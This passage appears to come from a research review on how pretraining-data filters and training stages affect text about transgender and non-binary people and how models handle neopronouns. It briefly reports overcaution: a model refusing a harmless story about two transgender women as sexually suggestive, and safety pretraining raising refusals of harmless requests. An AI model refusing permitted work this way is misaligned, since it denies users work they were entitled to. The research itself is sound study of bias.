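In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The newspapers rarely give details about individual writers, but the researchers could match each school's location with census data. Schools in urban areas and in places with more graduates and more expensive homes had higher average scores.

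The differences were modest. A newspaper's average score was one percentage point higher with a doubling of local home values or a 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population. OpenAI's sampling rule would amplify these differences, since each extra point raises a page's chance of being kept by roughly 5% to 9%.

Gururangan and colleagues write that the standard corpora are less likely to include people with "non-dominant" gender identities. They infer this from research on who writes for Wikipedia, Reddit and the press. Their experiment doesn't test the claim because it has no variable for gender.

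Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those on a topic with the typical words "people", "women" and "media" scored 20 points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. A student's column on transgender rights might therefore score well because it resembles political news, while a first-person essay about coming out might score somewhat worse. The filtered text would then contain more arguments about transgender people and fewer of their own accounts, even if the total amount of text stayed the same.

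Gururangan and colleagues also found that the classifier scored prize-winning poetry and plays below self-published novels, which they describe as fan fiction. Gender minorities write a large share of fan fiction, so this result is evidence against the idea that the filter systematically discards their writing. The filter gives higher scores to long stretches of ordinary prose, and doubling the length of an opinion piece raised its score by 9 points.

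*AboutMe* tested ten filters on a much wider range of websites, six for quality and four for detecting English. It left out gender because few people state theirs on an "about" page and a guess could be wrong. It found that nearly all the filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. If much of what gender minorities write about their own lives is on personal sites, this helps them slightly.

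Personal writing gets both high and low scores. In one cluster of websites, the typical words were "blog", "like" and "love". The copy of GPT-3's classifier put 16% of these sites' pages in the bottom tenth of all scores and another 16% in the top tenth. A classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its reference put 21% of them in the bottom tenth. The two filters that used Wikipedia itself as their reference, one a classifier and the other a perplexity model, agreed only weakly on which topics scored high. Whether a page counts as an outlier therefore depends on both the reference and the method.

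The 21 or so sites in *AboutMe* that use neopronouns are too few for a useful test. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove about two of them if it removed them at the same rate as other pages. It could easily remove four, double the expected number, by chance.

The broadest test of newer filters is about race. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including models that rate pages, on web text that a classifier had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave lower scores to the African American texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference for good text, although one might expect such filters to score informal language lowest.

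The African American texts were also about a third shorter on average, and the classifier's labels are as doubtful here as they were for C4. Still, the result makes it risky to infer a filter's effect on a group from the filter's reference text. For example, even if Wikipedia has few biographies of transgender people, a Wikipedia-based filter may not remove text about them.

### A quality filter that removed more men

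Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how filters change the mix of people a corpus mentions. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to learn which filters developers use. According to their survey, the developers of GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM, Mamba and MAmmoTH2 selected text by quality. They found no description of a filter for harmful content for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several other models, so readers can't tell from the benchmark what those developers did.

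They then took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. A program found people's names and linked them to Wikidata, producing an average of 128,000 mentions per sample. The researchers divided these by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", which includes people from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones. For the quality filters, they trained two simple classifiers, one using Wikipedia as its example of good text and the other using OpenWebText.

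| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The percentages are the share of mentions that each filter removed. The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often, and both quality filters removed mentions of men more often. The quality filters also changed the overall gender mix much more. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The word list would lower that to 21.2%, and the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%.

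Stranisci and Hardmeier nevertheless conclude that filtering makes women's underrepresentation worse. They set the quality filters aside because these don't reliably remove harmful text, so the loss of mentions of men can't be a side effect of removing harm. That is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't bear on representation, because a deleted mention is missing from the corpus whatever the filter was for. A developer who used both the word list and the OpenWebText filter would probably end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the raw crawl.

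The researchers don't explain why men lost more. Pages made up mostly of names, such as sports results, could be part of the reason, since one page can list dozens of men.

The benchmark can't show whether filtering removes text about gender minorities, because it classifies everyone as a man or a woman. It also counts only named people with a Wikidata entry, so it would miss a guide to hormone treatment or a blogger's account of coming out. The 2026 audit, which Stranisci also led, separated transgender from cisgender mentions but didn't test any quality filters.

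The quality filters kept sentences flagged by the word lists or toxicity classifiers more often than average. The OpenWebText filter kept 69% of flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences. Word lists seem to flag text about transgender people more often than other text. If the quality filters also keep this text at a higher rate, they would increase its share and offset some of the loss from the blocklist. This is only a guess, because most flagged sentences have nothing to do with gender minorities.

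### Captions that mention transgender people

Researchers have tested only one quality filter on words for gender minorities, and it works on pictures with captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied it to 12.8 million picture-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives a picture and a caption similar embeddings if they match. It scores each pair by the similarity of the two embeddings and keeps the pairs above a threshold, which Hong and colleagues set to keep the top 30%.

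Hong and colleagues searched the captions for the same identity terms that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. Captions with "transgender", "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual" or "bisexual" failed much more often than captions with other identity terms. They also searched for "non-binary", but don't name it among the terms that failed more often. The result for "transgender" is stronger than the one for C4's blocklist, where the word ranked in the middle, near "female".

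The comparison is with other identity terms, and captions containing those terms generally pass this filter at high rates. Of the captions that mentioned women, 61% passed, twice the rate for all pairs. Captions containing a given term could therefore pass much less often than captions that mention women and still pass about as often as the average caption, in which case the filter would not reduce that term's share of the dataset.

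Hong and colleagues say they have not shown a causal effect. Captions about different groups come from different websites, and caption quality varies by site, which could explain the result. Pornography is another possible explanation, but probably not a sufficient one, because about 25% of the pairs from explicit websites passed, not far below the overall 30%. A simpler possibility is that being transgender is usually not visible. CLIP may give the caption "transgender author at a book fair" a lower score than "author at a book fair" because nothing in the photograph confirms the word "transgender".

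If so, the effect wouldn't carry over to text filters, because they don't compare words with pictures. CLIP filtering has been used to select training data for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. For a plain-text corpus, the study shows only that a filter can treat identity terms differently even if nobody designed it to detect offensive content.

### An experiment that would test the claim

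Researchers have measured large effects of quality filters on the mix of topics, locations and dialects in text, and on mentions of men and women. Given how perplexity works, some filters plausibly delete short texts that contain neopronouns. No one has tested whether any text filter lowers the share of writing by or about gender minorities.

A researcher could test this with public data by taking a Common Crawl snapshot, finding the pages about gender minorities, and running several filters on those pages and on a comparison group. The search method from Stranisci and colleagues' audit would find many of the pages about gender minorities, and people would have to read a sample to weed out false matches. The comparison pages should have the same lengths and come from the same kinds of site, because length alone changes the filters' scores.

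The test would need a fairly large sample. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of ordinary pages and 9% of pages about transgender people, which would reduce those pages' share of the corpus by about a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researcher would need about 13,500 pages in each group. At the rate in *ROBBIE*, 4.5 million Common Crawl pages would include that many containing the word "transgender". "Nonbinary" is about 40 times rarer, so finding enough pages with that word might require searching 180 million, which is still a small part of one snapshot.

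A second test would separate the effect of the words from that of the subject by changing only "she" to "xe", or "a transgender teacher" to "a left-handed teacher", and scoring both versions of the page. If the scores barely differed but pages about transgender people still passed the filter less often, the cause would have to be something else about those pages, such as their style or the sites they come from.

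To study whether filters remove text written by gender minorities, a researcher could search the 2.6 million personal websites in *AboutMe* for people who describe themselves as transgender or non-binary. The dataset pairs each self-description with another page from the same site, so the researcher could run the filters on whatever these people write about, including databases and gardening. The researcher should publish only totals, since a list of the sites would expose their owners. If one site owner in 1,000 mentioned being transgender or non-binary, there would be 2,600 sites, enough to distinguish a removal rate of 13% from the expected 10%.

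## Does the shortage of text change what language models do?

Most language models tested in early 2023 got neopronouns wrong nine times out of ten, even when the prompt specified a person's pronouns. By mid-2025, the best models got them right about 97% of the time in a similar test. The shortage of text probably explains part of the early failure, but larger models and better training fixed most of it, and there is no sign that neopronouns had become common in the data. Models also link gender minorities to mental illness and hardship, which seems to depend more on the content of the training text than on the amount.

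### From the corpus to the model

Researchers have given several reasons to expect the shortage of text to affect what models do. A model should learn little about a word that rarely appears in its training text. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, also tend to break rare words into fragments, which makes those words harder to learn. And if much of the text that mentions a group is hostile, a model will learn to follow mentions of that group with hostile text.

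Scarcity and hostility probably affect different words. "Transgender" is common enough in web crawls that a lack of examples can hardly explain a model's errors with it, but scarcity is a much better explanation for errors with the pronoun "xe".

### How a tokenizer splits a neopronoun

Many popular models use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Suppose a tiny corpus contains "he" 500 times, "her" 1,000 times, "it" 200 times, "item" 300 times and "xem" twice, and there is room for five joins:

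| Join | Pair | Occurrences | "her" | "item" | "xem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | h·e·r | i·t·e·m | x·e·m |
| 1 | h + e | 1,500 | he·r | i·t·e·m | x·e·m |
| 2 | he + r | 1,000 | her | i·t·e·m | x·e·m |
| 3 | i + t | 500 | her | it·e·m | x·e·m |
| 4 | e + m | 302 | her | it·em | x·em |
| 5 | it + em | 300 | her | item | x·em |

The only pair left is "x" and "em", which occurs twice, but the vocabulary is full, so the tokenizer doesn't join them. Real tokenizers make tens of thousands of joins, but "xem" is too rare to be joined there either. The model receives it as "x" followed by "em". Because "em" is also a fragment of other words, the model learns a blend of all that token's uses.

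Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, found that the forms of "he" and "she" averaged 1.20 tokens each, while the forms of nine neopronoun sets averaged 1.87. Some neopronouns, including "xe" and "ve", are single tokens, presumably because those letters often occur together in other text. A neopronoun can therefore have its own token even if the model has never seen it used as a pronoun.

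### The 2023 pronoun tests

Each test item in *MISGENDERED* states a person's pronouns and then leaves a blank where one of them belongs. The researchers tested 19 models with up to about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Instead of letting the model write freely, a program compared eleven pronouns of the right grammatical form for each blank and picked the one the model gave the highest probability.

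The models averaged 75.9% correct for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Random guessing among eleven options would score about 9%, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns.

*MISGENDERED* suggests that scarce training examples and memorised links between names and pronouns may explain the low scores. Scarcity alone doesn't explain all of the results. "They" is more common than "he" in C4, although its singular use may well be scarce. The best-scoring neopronoun was "thon" (18.1%), which hardly anyone uses. "Co" scored 2.1% even though it appears 172 million times in C4, but nearly all of those uses must be something other than the pronoun.

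The models also often failed to follow the stated pronouns. When the right answer was "he", they chose it 92.1% of the time for people with typically male names and 34.7% of the time for people with typically female names. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain this gap, because every model has seen many examples of "he". The errors arose partly because the models relied on the name instead of the stated pronouns, which hurts neopronouns most because few names suggest one.

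In OPT, a family of open models from Meta all trained on the same corpus, accuracy on "they" rose from 21.2% in the model with 350 million parameters to 94.2% in the model with 6.7 billion. The corpus evidently contained enough text for the larger model to learn "they". But that model was right only 11.9% of the time on neopronouns, and in another family, BLOOM, accuracy on "they" fell slightly as model size increased.

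Adding examples to the prompt helped a lot. The neopronoun score of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, rose from 16.5% with no examples to 51.6% with two solved examples and 64.7% with twenty. The model had already learned enough about pronouns in general to use an unfamiliar one. GPT-J, however, peaked at 45.4% with six examples and fell to 30.5% with twenty.

Ovalle and colleagues built a test called TANGO from sentences in the Nonbinary Wiki to check whether models use people's correct pronouns in free writing. Each prompt introduces someone with a pronoun, the model continues the text, and a program checks whether the next pronoun matches. Paid raters also judged 1,200 of the continuations. By the raters' count, GPT-2 used the right pronoun 82% of the time for "he" and "she", 46% for "they" and 10% for neopronouns. GPT-Neo's figures were 84%, 37% and 17%. OPT used the right neopronoun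 61% of the time, partly because it repeated the prompt. The raters mislabelled 45% of neopronoun examples in a trial, and 17% after a short lesson.

Two of the results look like direct traces of the training text. All three models used "they" more consistently for a person described as, for example, "the cellist in my orchestra" than for a person with a name, and English writers have long used singular "they" for people they don't know. The models also put "the" or "a" before 43% of their uses of "fae" as a subject. "Fae" is also a word for fairies, so the training text will have contained many examples of the noun and few of the pronoun.

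The same researchers tested an early version of ChatGPT, which scored 96% on "he" and "she", 95% on "they" and 74% on neopronouns. It hardly ever treated a neopronoun as a noun.

### Changing only the tokenizer

The experiment in *Tokenization Matters* isolates the effect of splitting. The researchers took 462,345 Wikipedia biographies containing "he" or "she" and changed a tenth of the pronouns to forms of "xe". They then used these biographies to fine-tune the smallest version of Pythia, a 70-million-parameter model from an open family trained on the Pile. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of text. One copy of the model kept its original tokenizer, and another got a single token for each form of "xe".

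| Model | Chose "xe" when correct | Preferred an error such as "the xe" | Chose the wrong form of "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7% | 85% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned, original tokenizer | 14.5% | 89% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned, whole tokens | 37.8% | 27% | 57% |
| Whole tokens, adjusting only the numbers that represent tokens | 53.6% | 35% | 60% |

The first two rows show that examples help. The second and third rows used the same text, so only the tokenizer can explain the rise from 14.5% to 37.8%. The researchers argue that models misgender people because they haven't learned neopronouns as pronouns, and the large fall in errors such as "the xe" supports this. But the last column barely improved. Even when the tokenizer kept neopronouns whole, the model confused "xe" with "xem" or another form more than half the time, so it had learned which pronoun belongs to whom better than it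 had learned the grammar.

No natural corpus has nearly as many neopronouns as these biographies. The largest model in the experiment had 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. According to *Tokenization Matters*, GPT-4 and Claude also use byte-pair encoding. Their successors handle neopronouns well, so a large model can evidently do so even when the words are split.

### What newer models do

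Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the fill-in-the-blank test on five models in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without examples in the prompt, averaged over each group of pronouns:

| Model | "he" and "she" | "they" | Eight neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in *MISGENDERED* (2023) | 76 | 34 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 98 | 97 |
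| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87 | 94 | 74 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89 | 64 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 24 | 31 |

Tang and colleagues write that the leading models still struggle with "xe" and "ze", but in their own tables GPT-4o and Claude scored at least 96% on both. Claude did better on neopronouns than on "he" and "she". For these two models, the gap found in the 2023 tests had closed or reversed.

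A shortage of text probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's result. A model that writes fluent English has been trained on many examples of "he", yet DeepSeek-V3 got "he" right only 21% of the time. With solved examples in the prompt, its score on "he" rose to 78% and its average on neopronouns to 89%, so the format of the task may have caused the earlier errors. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen were trained on less English text and fewer non-binary pronouns, but they didn't test this.

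Grammar accounts for some of the remaining errors. Across all the pronouns, Qwen-Turbo got 91% of subject forms right but only 34% of forms like "hers" and "xyrs". The 2023 models were also less accurate on "hers" and "his" than on "she" and "he", so a low score on "xyrs" isn't entirely due to the rarity of the pronoun set.

The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 models wrote their answers instead of choosing from eleven options. The task is also partly easy because the prompt has just listed every form, so the model only has to copy the right one. It would be harder if a person mentioned their pronouns once, early in a long conversation. All five models are at least a year old.

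Tests of free writing are less encouraging. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that they still show significant bias related to non-binary people. For one part of the index, they expanded TANGO to 2,200 prompts covering eleven pronoun sets and scored each model's consistency:

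score = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation of the eleven accuracies ÷ their mean)

The score measures how even a model's accuracy is across pronouns, so it can't replace the accuracies. A model with 10% accuracy on every pronoun would get a perfect 1, while one with 90% accuracy on "he", "she" and "they" and 30% on each of eight neopronouns would score 0.63.

In another part of the index, models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", and the researchers count the pronouns. They had to leave out "they" because most of the models used it so often that it would have skewed the results. To get a perfect score, a model must use the remaining ten sets of pronouns equally often, which would mean using neopronouns for 80% of doctors. Hardly anyone would want that, so a low score on this part is weak evidence of harm.

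### What models associate with the words

Pronouns are a small part of what a model can get wrong. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) gave 16 open models the start of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and compared the probabilities they assigned to endings such as "a man", "transgender" and "nonbinary". The baseline was 47 unrelated nouns, including "windscreen".

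The largest T5 model in the study rated all five terms for gender minorities as less likely than a typical unrelated noun. Mixtral, a much larger model, did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", which include some of the rarer terms. A model that had learned that "genderqueer" describes a person should rate it as more likely than "windscreen", so these results are good evidence that the models learned the terms poorly. T5 was trained on C4, whose blocklist removed pages containing "penis" or "vagina", two of the ten sex characteristics in the test sentences. But T5 also failed on the other eight, so the blocklist's effect on those two words can't fully explain its results.

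Larger models linked gender more closely to sex characteristics. The rank correlation between model size and the strength of the link was 0.89, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a stronger link. In each family, the largest model had a stronger link than the smallest. The GPT-2 models all learned from WebText, so differences in data can't explain the pattern among them. Larger models can match their training text more closely, and most text describes people with a prostate as men.

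Hafner and colleagues consider this a harm because it erases people whose gender and body don't match that pattern. A sceptic could answer that most people with prostates are men and that a good predictor should reflect this. The score doesn't distinguish a model that has learned what is typical from one that rules out exceptions.

The study also measured how likely models were to complete sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with each of 110 illnesses. When the sentence was about a gender minority instead of a man, the probability of mental illnesses generally rose more than that of physical ones. Researchers have linked the discrimination transgender people face to higher rates of depression and anxiety, so a model could learn the association from accurate health research, but it could also learn it from outdated psychiatric manuals or insults. In each case, the association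 would come from the content of the text rather than a shortage of it.

Another way to look for weak learning is to examine a model's internal representations of text. Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, fed models video transcripts from 168 YouTubers and trained a classifier to predict each speaker's gender identity from these representations. The classifier beat chance for cisgender, transgender and non-binary speakers, so the models had captured something about how all these people talk, but it did not perform equally well for all groups.

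That could be partly due to topic, since the transgender and non-binary speakers talked more about LGBTQ issues. It could also be due to the individual speakers, because only six were transgender men, though the researchers could still detect gender after removing words specific to individual speakers. None of this shows whether models handle words for gender minorities poorly, which is the problem that scarce text is supposed to cause.

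The main alternative to scarcity as an explanation for harmful model behaviour is hostile or ignorant text. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) surveyed 120 transgender and non-binary Americans about such behaviour and held workshops with 20 more. Several participants blamed text about transgender people by writers who aren't transgender. The researchers also asked a model for five plots about a transgender man called Alex, and all five were about his identity. When they left out the word "transgender", none were. Wikipedia's biographies of transgender women and non-binary people have a similar emphasis, so it is plausible that the model's emphasis comes from its training text, although Ungless and colleagues didn't trace it to that source.

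Another of their examples probably has a different cause. A model refused to write a story about two transgender women because it wasn't supposed to produce sexually suggestive material. Developers add such rules after pretraining, and a model can apply them too broadly no matter how much text it was trained on.

### Adding text by and about LGBTQ people

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that came closer to changing the data. The researchers asked 295 LGBTQ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ group, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the LGBTQ group. A score of 50 means no preference.

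Twenty models averaged 66.5 overall, with 65.4 on transgender people and 70.8 on non-binary people, but scores varied widely between models. The three GPT-2 models, all trained on the same text, scored 56, 27 and 44 on transgender people, so the makeup of a corpus doesn't determine this score by itself.

The researchers then fine-tuned 16 of the models on about 119,000 news articles about LGBTQ issues and, separately, on 4.3 million tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the articles and to 49.5 with the tweets. Felkner and colleagues conclude that text written by members of a community reduces bias more than text written about them by outsiders.

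The average of 49.5 is close to the ideal 50 only because high and low scores cancel out. Eight of the 16 models ended up below 50, some far below. Before fine-tuning, the models were on average 16.5 points away from 50. Fine-tuning on news reduced that distance to 9.2, and fine-tuning on tweets reduced it to 7.5, so the tweets had a much smaller advantage by this measure. For non-binary people, the news worked better than the tweets.

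The tweets differed from the news in attitude as well as authorship. The researchers found many of them through hashtags used by opponents of anti-transgender bills, so the tweets were mostly sympathetic, and some of the people who wrote them must have been cisgender supporters. The experiment also had no comparison group that got an equal amount of text on another subject. It is good evidence that a few million sentences can change a model's associations, but it doesn't show that scarcity caused the original ones. Sympathetic text by cisgender people might have worked equally well.

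### Training after pretraining

Chatbots go through further training that base models don't. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Such training can change how a model handles text about minorities, as can the detoxifying methods that Xu and colleagues tested.

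Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, measured the effect of each stage on four open models. They used 90,000 TANGO prompts that state someone's gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid", and had a classifier judge whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for gender minorities than for men and women:

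| Model | Base | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Fine-tuning combined with DPO widened the gap in three of the four models. The gap in Llama 13B, initially the smallest, more than tripled. DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B. The paper reports the Llama 7B result as a significant improvement, but the change is only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

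The classifier's scores may change just because a text contains words for gender minorities, as happens with toxicity classifiers, and it may mark a sympathetic account of someone's hardship as negative. These possible errors make the size of each gap uncertain, but they affect the changes between stages less because the prompts and the classifier stayed the same.

The later training data had its own gaps. The researchers searched the three preference datasets for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" and found 1,043 examples in one, 250 in another and 12 in the third. The largest group came from Reddit and included arguments over transgender athletes. Some of the other examples contained insults, to teach the model to refuse. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on the preferred answers without the rejected ones for contrast taught the models some of the hostility, but they didn't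 test this.

Ovalle and colleagues also checked whether the finished models inherited their preferences from the models they started from. Using sentence pairs from *WinoQueer*, they found that seven of the eight models trained with DPO favoured applying a stigmatising statement to gender minorities more than half the time, and one did so in 91.5% of pairs. The correlation between the finished models' preferences and those of their starting models ranged from −0.37 to 0.21. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. They stress that some bias survives from the earlier stage, which is true of the Llama models, but most of the final pattern must have come from elsewhere.

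### Same text, different models

The OPT and GPT-2 comparisons use the same text and change the size of the model. It would be more informative here to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with text by or about gender minorities and one without, but none of these studies did. The fine-tuning experiments added text to a model that had already been pretrained, where recent examples can have an outsized effect.

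Deleting the documents that contain "transgender" would be simple. *ROBBIE* found the word in about 0.3% of Common Crawl documents, so a researcher could replace all of them with random documents and leave 99.7% of the corpus unchanged. The researcher could also train a third model on the original number of documents about transgender people, but with neutral documents replacing the hostile ones, to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content.

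Choosing a model size would be harder, because most academic groups can afford to pretrain only small models. A test on the smallest OPT model would have suggested that its corpus was inadequate for learning singular "they", but the largest OPT model in the study learned it from the same text.

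## What has been proposed, and what are the objections?

Researchers and advocates want developers to publish how often their filters flag text about each group, use filters that read context, label flagged text instead of deleting it, add new text, and give the people concerned a say. Tests of these ideas have mostly measured how toxic or safe a model becomes. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of them raises the share of text by or about gender minorities in a pretraining corpus.

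### Publishing flag rates

Stranisci and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a filter's word list should also report how often the filter flags text that mentions different identity groups. A developer could measure this by running the filter on a sample of the crawl, which takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, propose a similar "Data Safety Report Card" that gives a dataset's safety score and the frequency of various kinds of harmful text. The card would need another table to cover identity groups.

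Such a report would have to include the filter's name, its threshold and the number of pages before filtering, a number the 2026 audit omits. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three toxicity classifiers on the same text, the classifiers flagged 459, 2,155 and 2,649 sentences. A rate published for one classifier therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

A gap in flag rates between groups doesn't prove that a filter is unfair. Suppose 20% of the pages that mention transgender people are pornographic or abusive, compared with 5% of other pages. A perfect filter would flag the pages that mention transgender people four times as often. A developer could make the two published rates match by keeping abuse of transgender people or by deleting other harmless pages. Publishing the share of harmless pages that the filter removes from each group would be more informative, but people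 would have to read samples and decide which pages are harmless.

The larger obstacle is that companies would have to volunteer the information. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), most companies with proprietary models filter text by their own policies or through outside services and don't disclose the criteria.

### Filters that read context

A filter that reads the whole page should be able to tell a guide to transition from a pornographic site that uses the same words. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a classifier called HarmFormer that reads up to 1,024 tokens. They had a large language model label 3 million web pages for harm and used 258,000 of them to train and test the classifier. Its F1 score was two points higher than a 512-token version's. The same language model labeled the test set, so the scores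 measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that report on harm. News stories about assaults on transgender women and charities' advice on dealing with harassment are pages of this kind, so much serious writing about gender minorities could fall into the category that this classifier handles worst.

Using a model that can read context also doesn't guarantee fairness. The three moderation models in the 2026 audit, all language models with 8 billion parameters, flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. But they were tested on single sentences, which provided little context.

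Running such models on a whole crawl takes a lot of computation. At about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 1.6 × 10²³ operations to process 10 trillion tokens. HarmFormer, with 149 million parameters, would need about a fiftieth of that. A developer could avoid most of this computation by keeping the word list and running the classifier only on the pages it flags, which were 7.6% of documents in C4's case.

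Another option is to remove individual tokens rather than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a filter that does this, which was designed to stop a model from learning a subject and was tested on medicine. A similar filter for sexual content would keep a page that explains "sex assigned at birth" in the corpus but might remove that phrase from it.

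### Labelling instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues also keep some harmful text in the corpus and insert a marker that warns of potentially unsafe content. The model learns to predict the marker along with the words around it. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations that make the marker unlikely to come next. Attempts to get harmful answers from the model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, but that drop is the combined effect of markers, filtering, rewritten text and practice at refusing. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

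*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes letting a model read risky words as context for what follows without training it to produce them. The researchers tried this on OLMo 1B, a small open model, by mixing about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit documents into the last 4 billion tokens of its training.

Both methods still rely on a classifier to decide which passages get the label. If it wrongly marks a transgender woman's account of her surgery as unsafe, one method teaches the model to avoid writing like hers, and the other never teaches the model to produce it. Counting words in the corpus would not reveal this bias, because both methods would leave the number of pages containing "transgender" unchanged.

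A label that only gives a page's source avoids this problem, because nobody's writing has to be classified as harmful. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address before its text during training. When the researchers started the model's output with English Wikipedia's address, the model wrote less toxic text, as scored by a version of Detoxify. But steering a model towards Wikipedia also steers it towards Wikipedia's conventions, including its near-total avoidance of neopronouns.

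### Adding text

Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned models on text about LGBTQ people, which changed the models' associations. Enough such text to affect pretraining is hard to find, because many writers on Archive of Our Own (AO3) don't want their work used for training and sites such as the Nonbinary Wiki are tiny.

The remaining option is synthetic text. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful web pages as safe, educational ones and produced more than 100 billion tokens this way. In one example, the page for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The same treatment would turn a transgender writer's angry post into someone else's explanation of why transgender people are angry, which would keep the subject in the training data but remove the writer's own account.

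Synthetic text would also spread the quirks of the models that generate it. Ungless and colleagues asked five models, all now old, for stories and other creative writing about characters of various genders. Two of Google's Gemini models used the word "chrysalis", for instance as the name of a lingerie shop or an alien planet, only when the request mentioned a transgender or non-binary identity. ChatGPT apparently took "demiman", a gender identity, to mean half a man, and wrote about a character who was half machine. *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, warns of "model collapse", in which errors accumulate as models learn from the output of earlier models.

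Synthetic text is better suited to teaching grammar. A program can replace "she" with "xe" in existing biographies, as *Tokenization Matters* did, without inventing anything about what transgender people are like. This costs almost nothing and could supply as many examples of a neopronoun as a developer wants.

### What transgender and non-binary people asked for

The Transing Transformers Toolkit, which Ungless and colleagues developed through surveys and workshops, is the most detailed evidence of what the people concerned want. It catalogues harmful model behaviours and suggests how to detect each one. The researchers began with existing studies, their own experiments with chatbots, a transgender forum on Reddit and a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran a two-part online survey. They report 120 respondents in the main text, but in the appendix they report that 110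 people completed the first part and 104 of those completed the second.

A recruitment company found the survey respondents, all adults in the United States. At least a quarter had to be trans women, a quarter trans men and a quarter non-binary, and at least 40% had to be non-white. Another 20 people, with professional or volunteer experience as well as personal experience, attended five three-hour workshops. The researchers paid $55 per survey respondent and $750 per workshop participant, or roughly $21,000 in total. This is a small expense for any company that can afford to pretrain a model.

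The second part of the survey asked how models should behave in difficult cases:

| Question | Most common answer | Respondents (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| How often should transgender and non-binary people appear in creative writing when the user hasn't asked for them? | As often as in the population | 80 |
| How often should stories about them focus on transition? | Less than half the time | 59 |
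| Should such stories mention hardships like discrimination and poverty more often than stories about other people? | Equally often | 47 |
| How should a model discuss which bathrooms transgender people use? | Present both sides and endorse the pro-transgender one | 50 |

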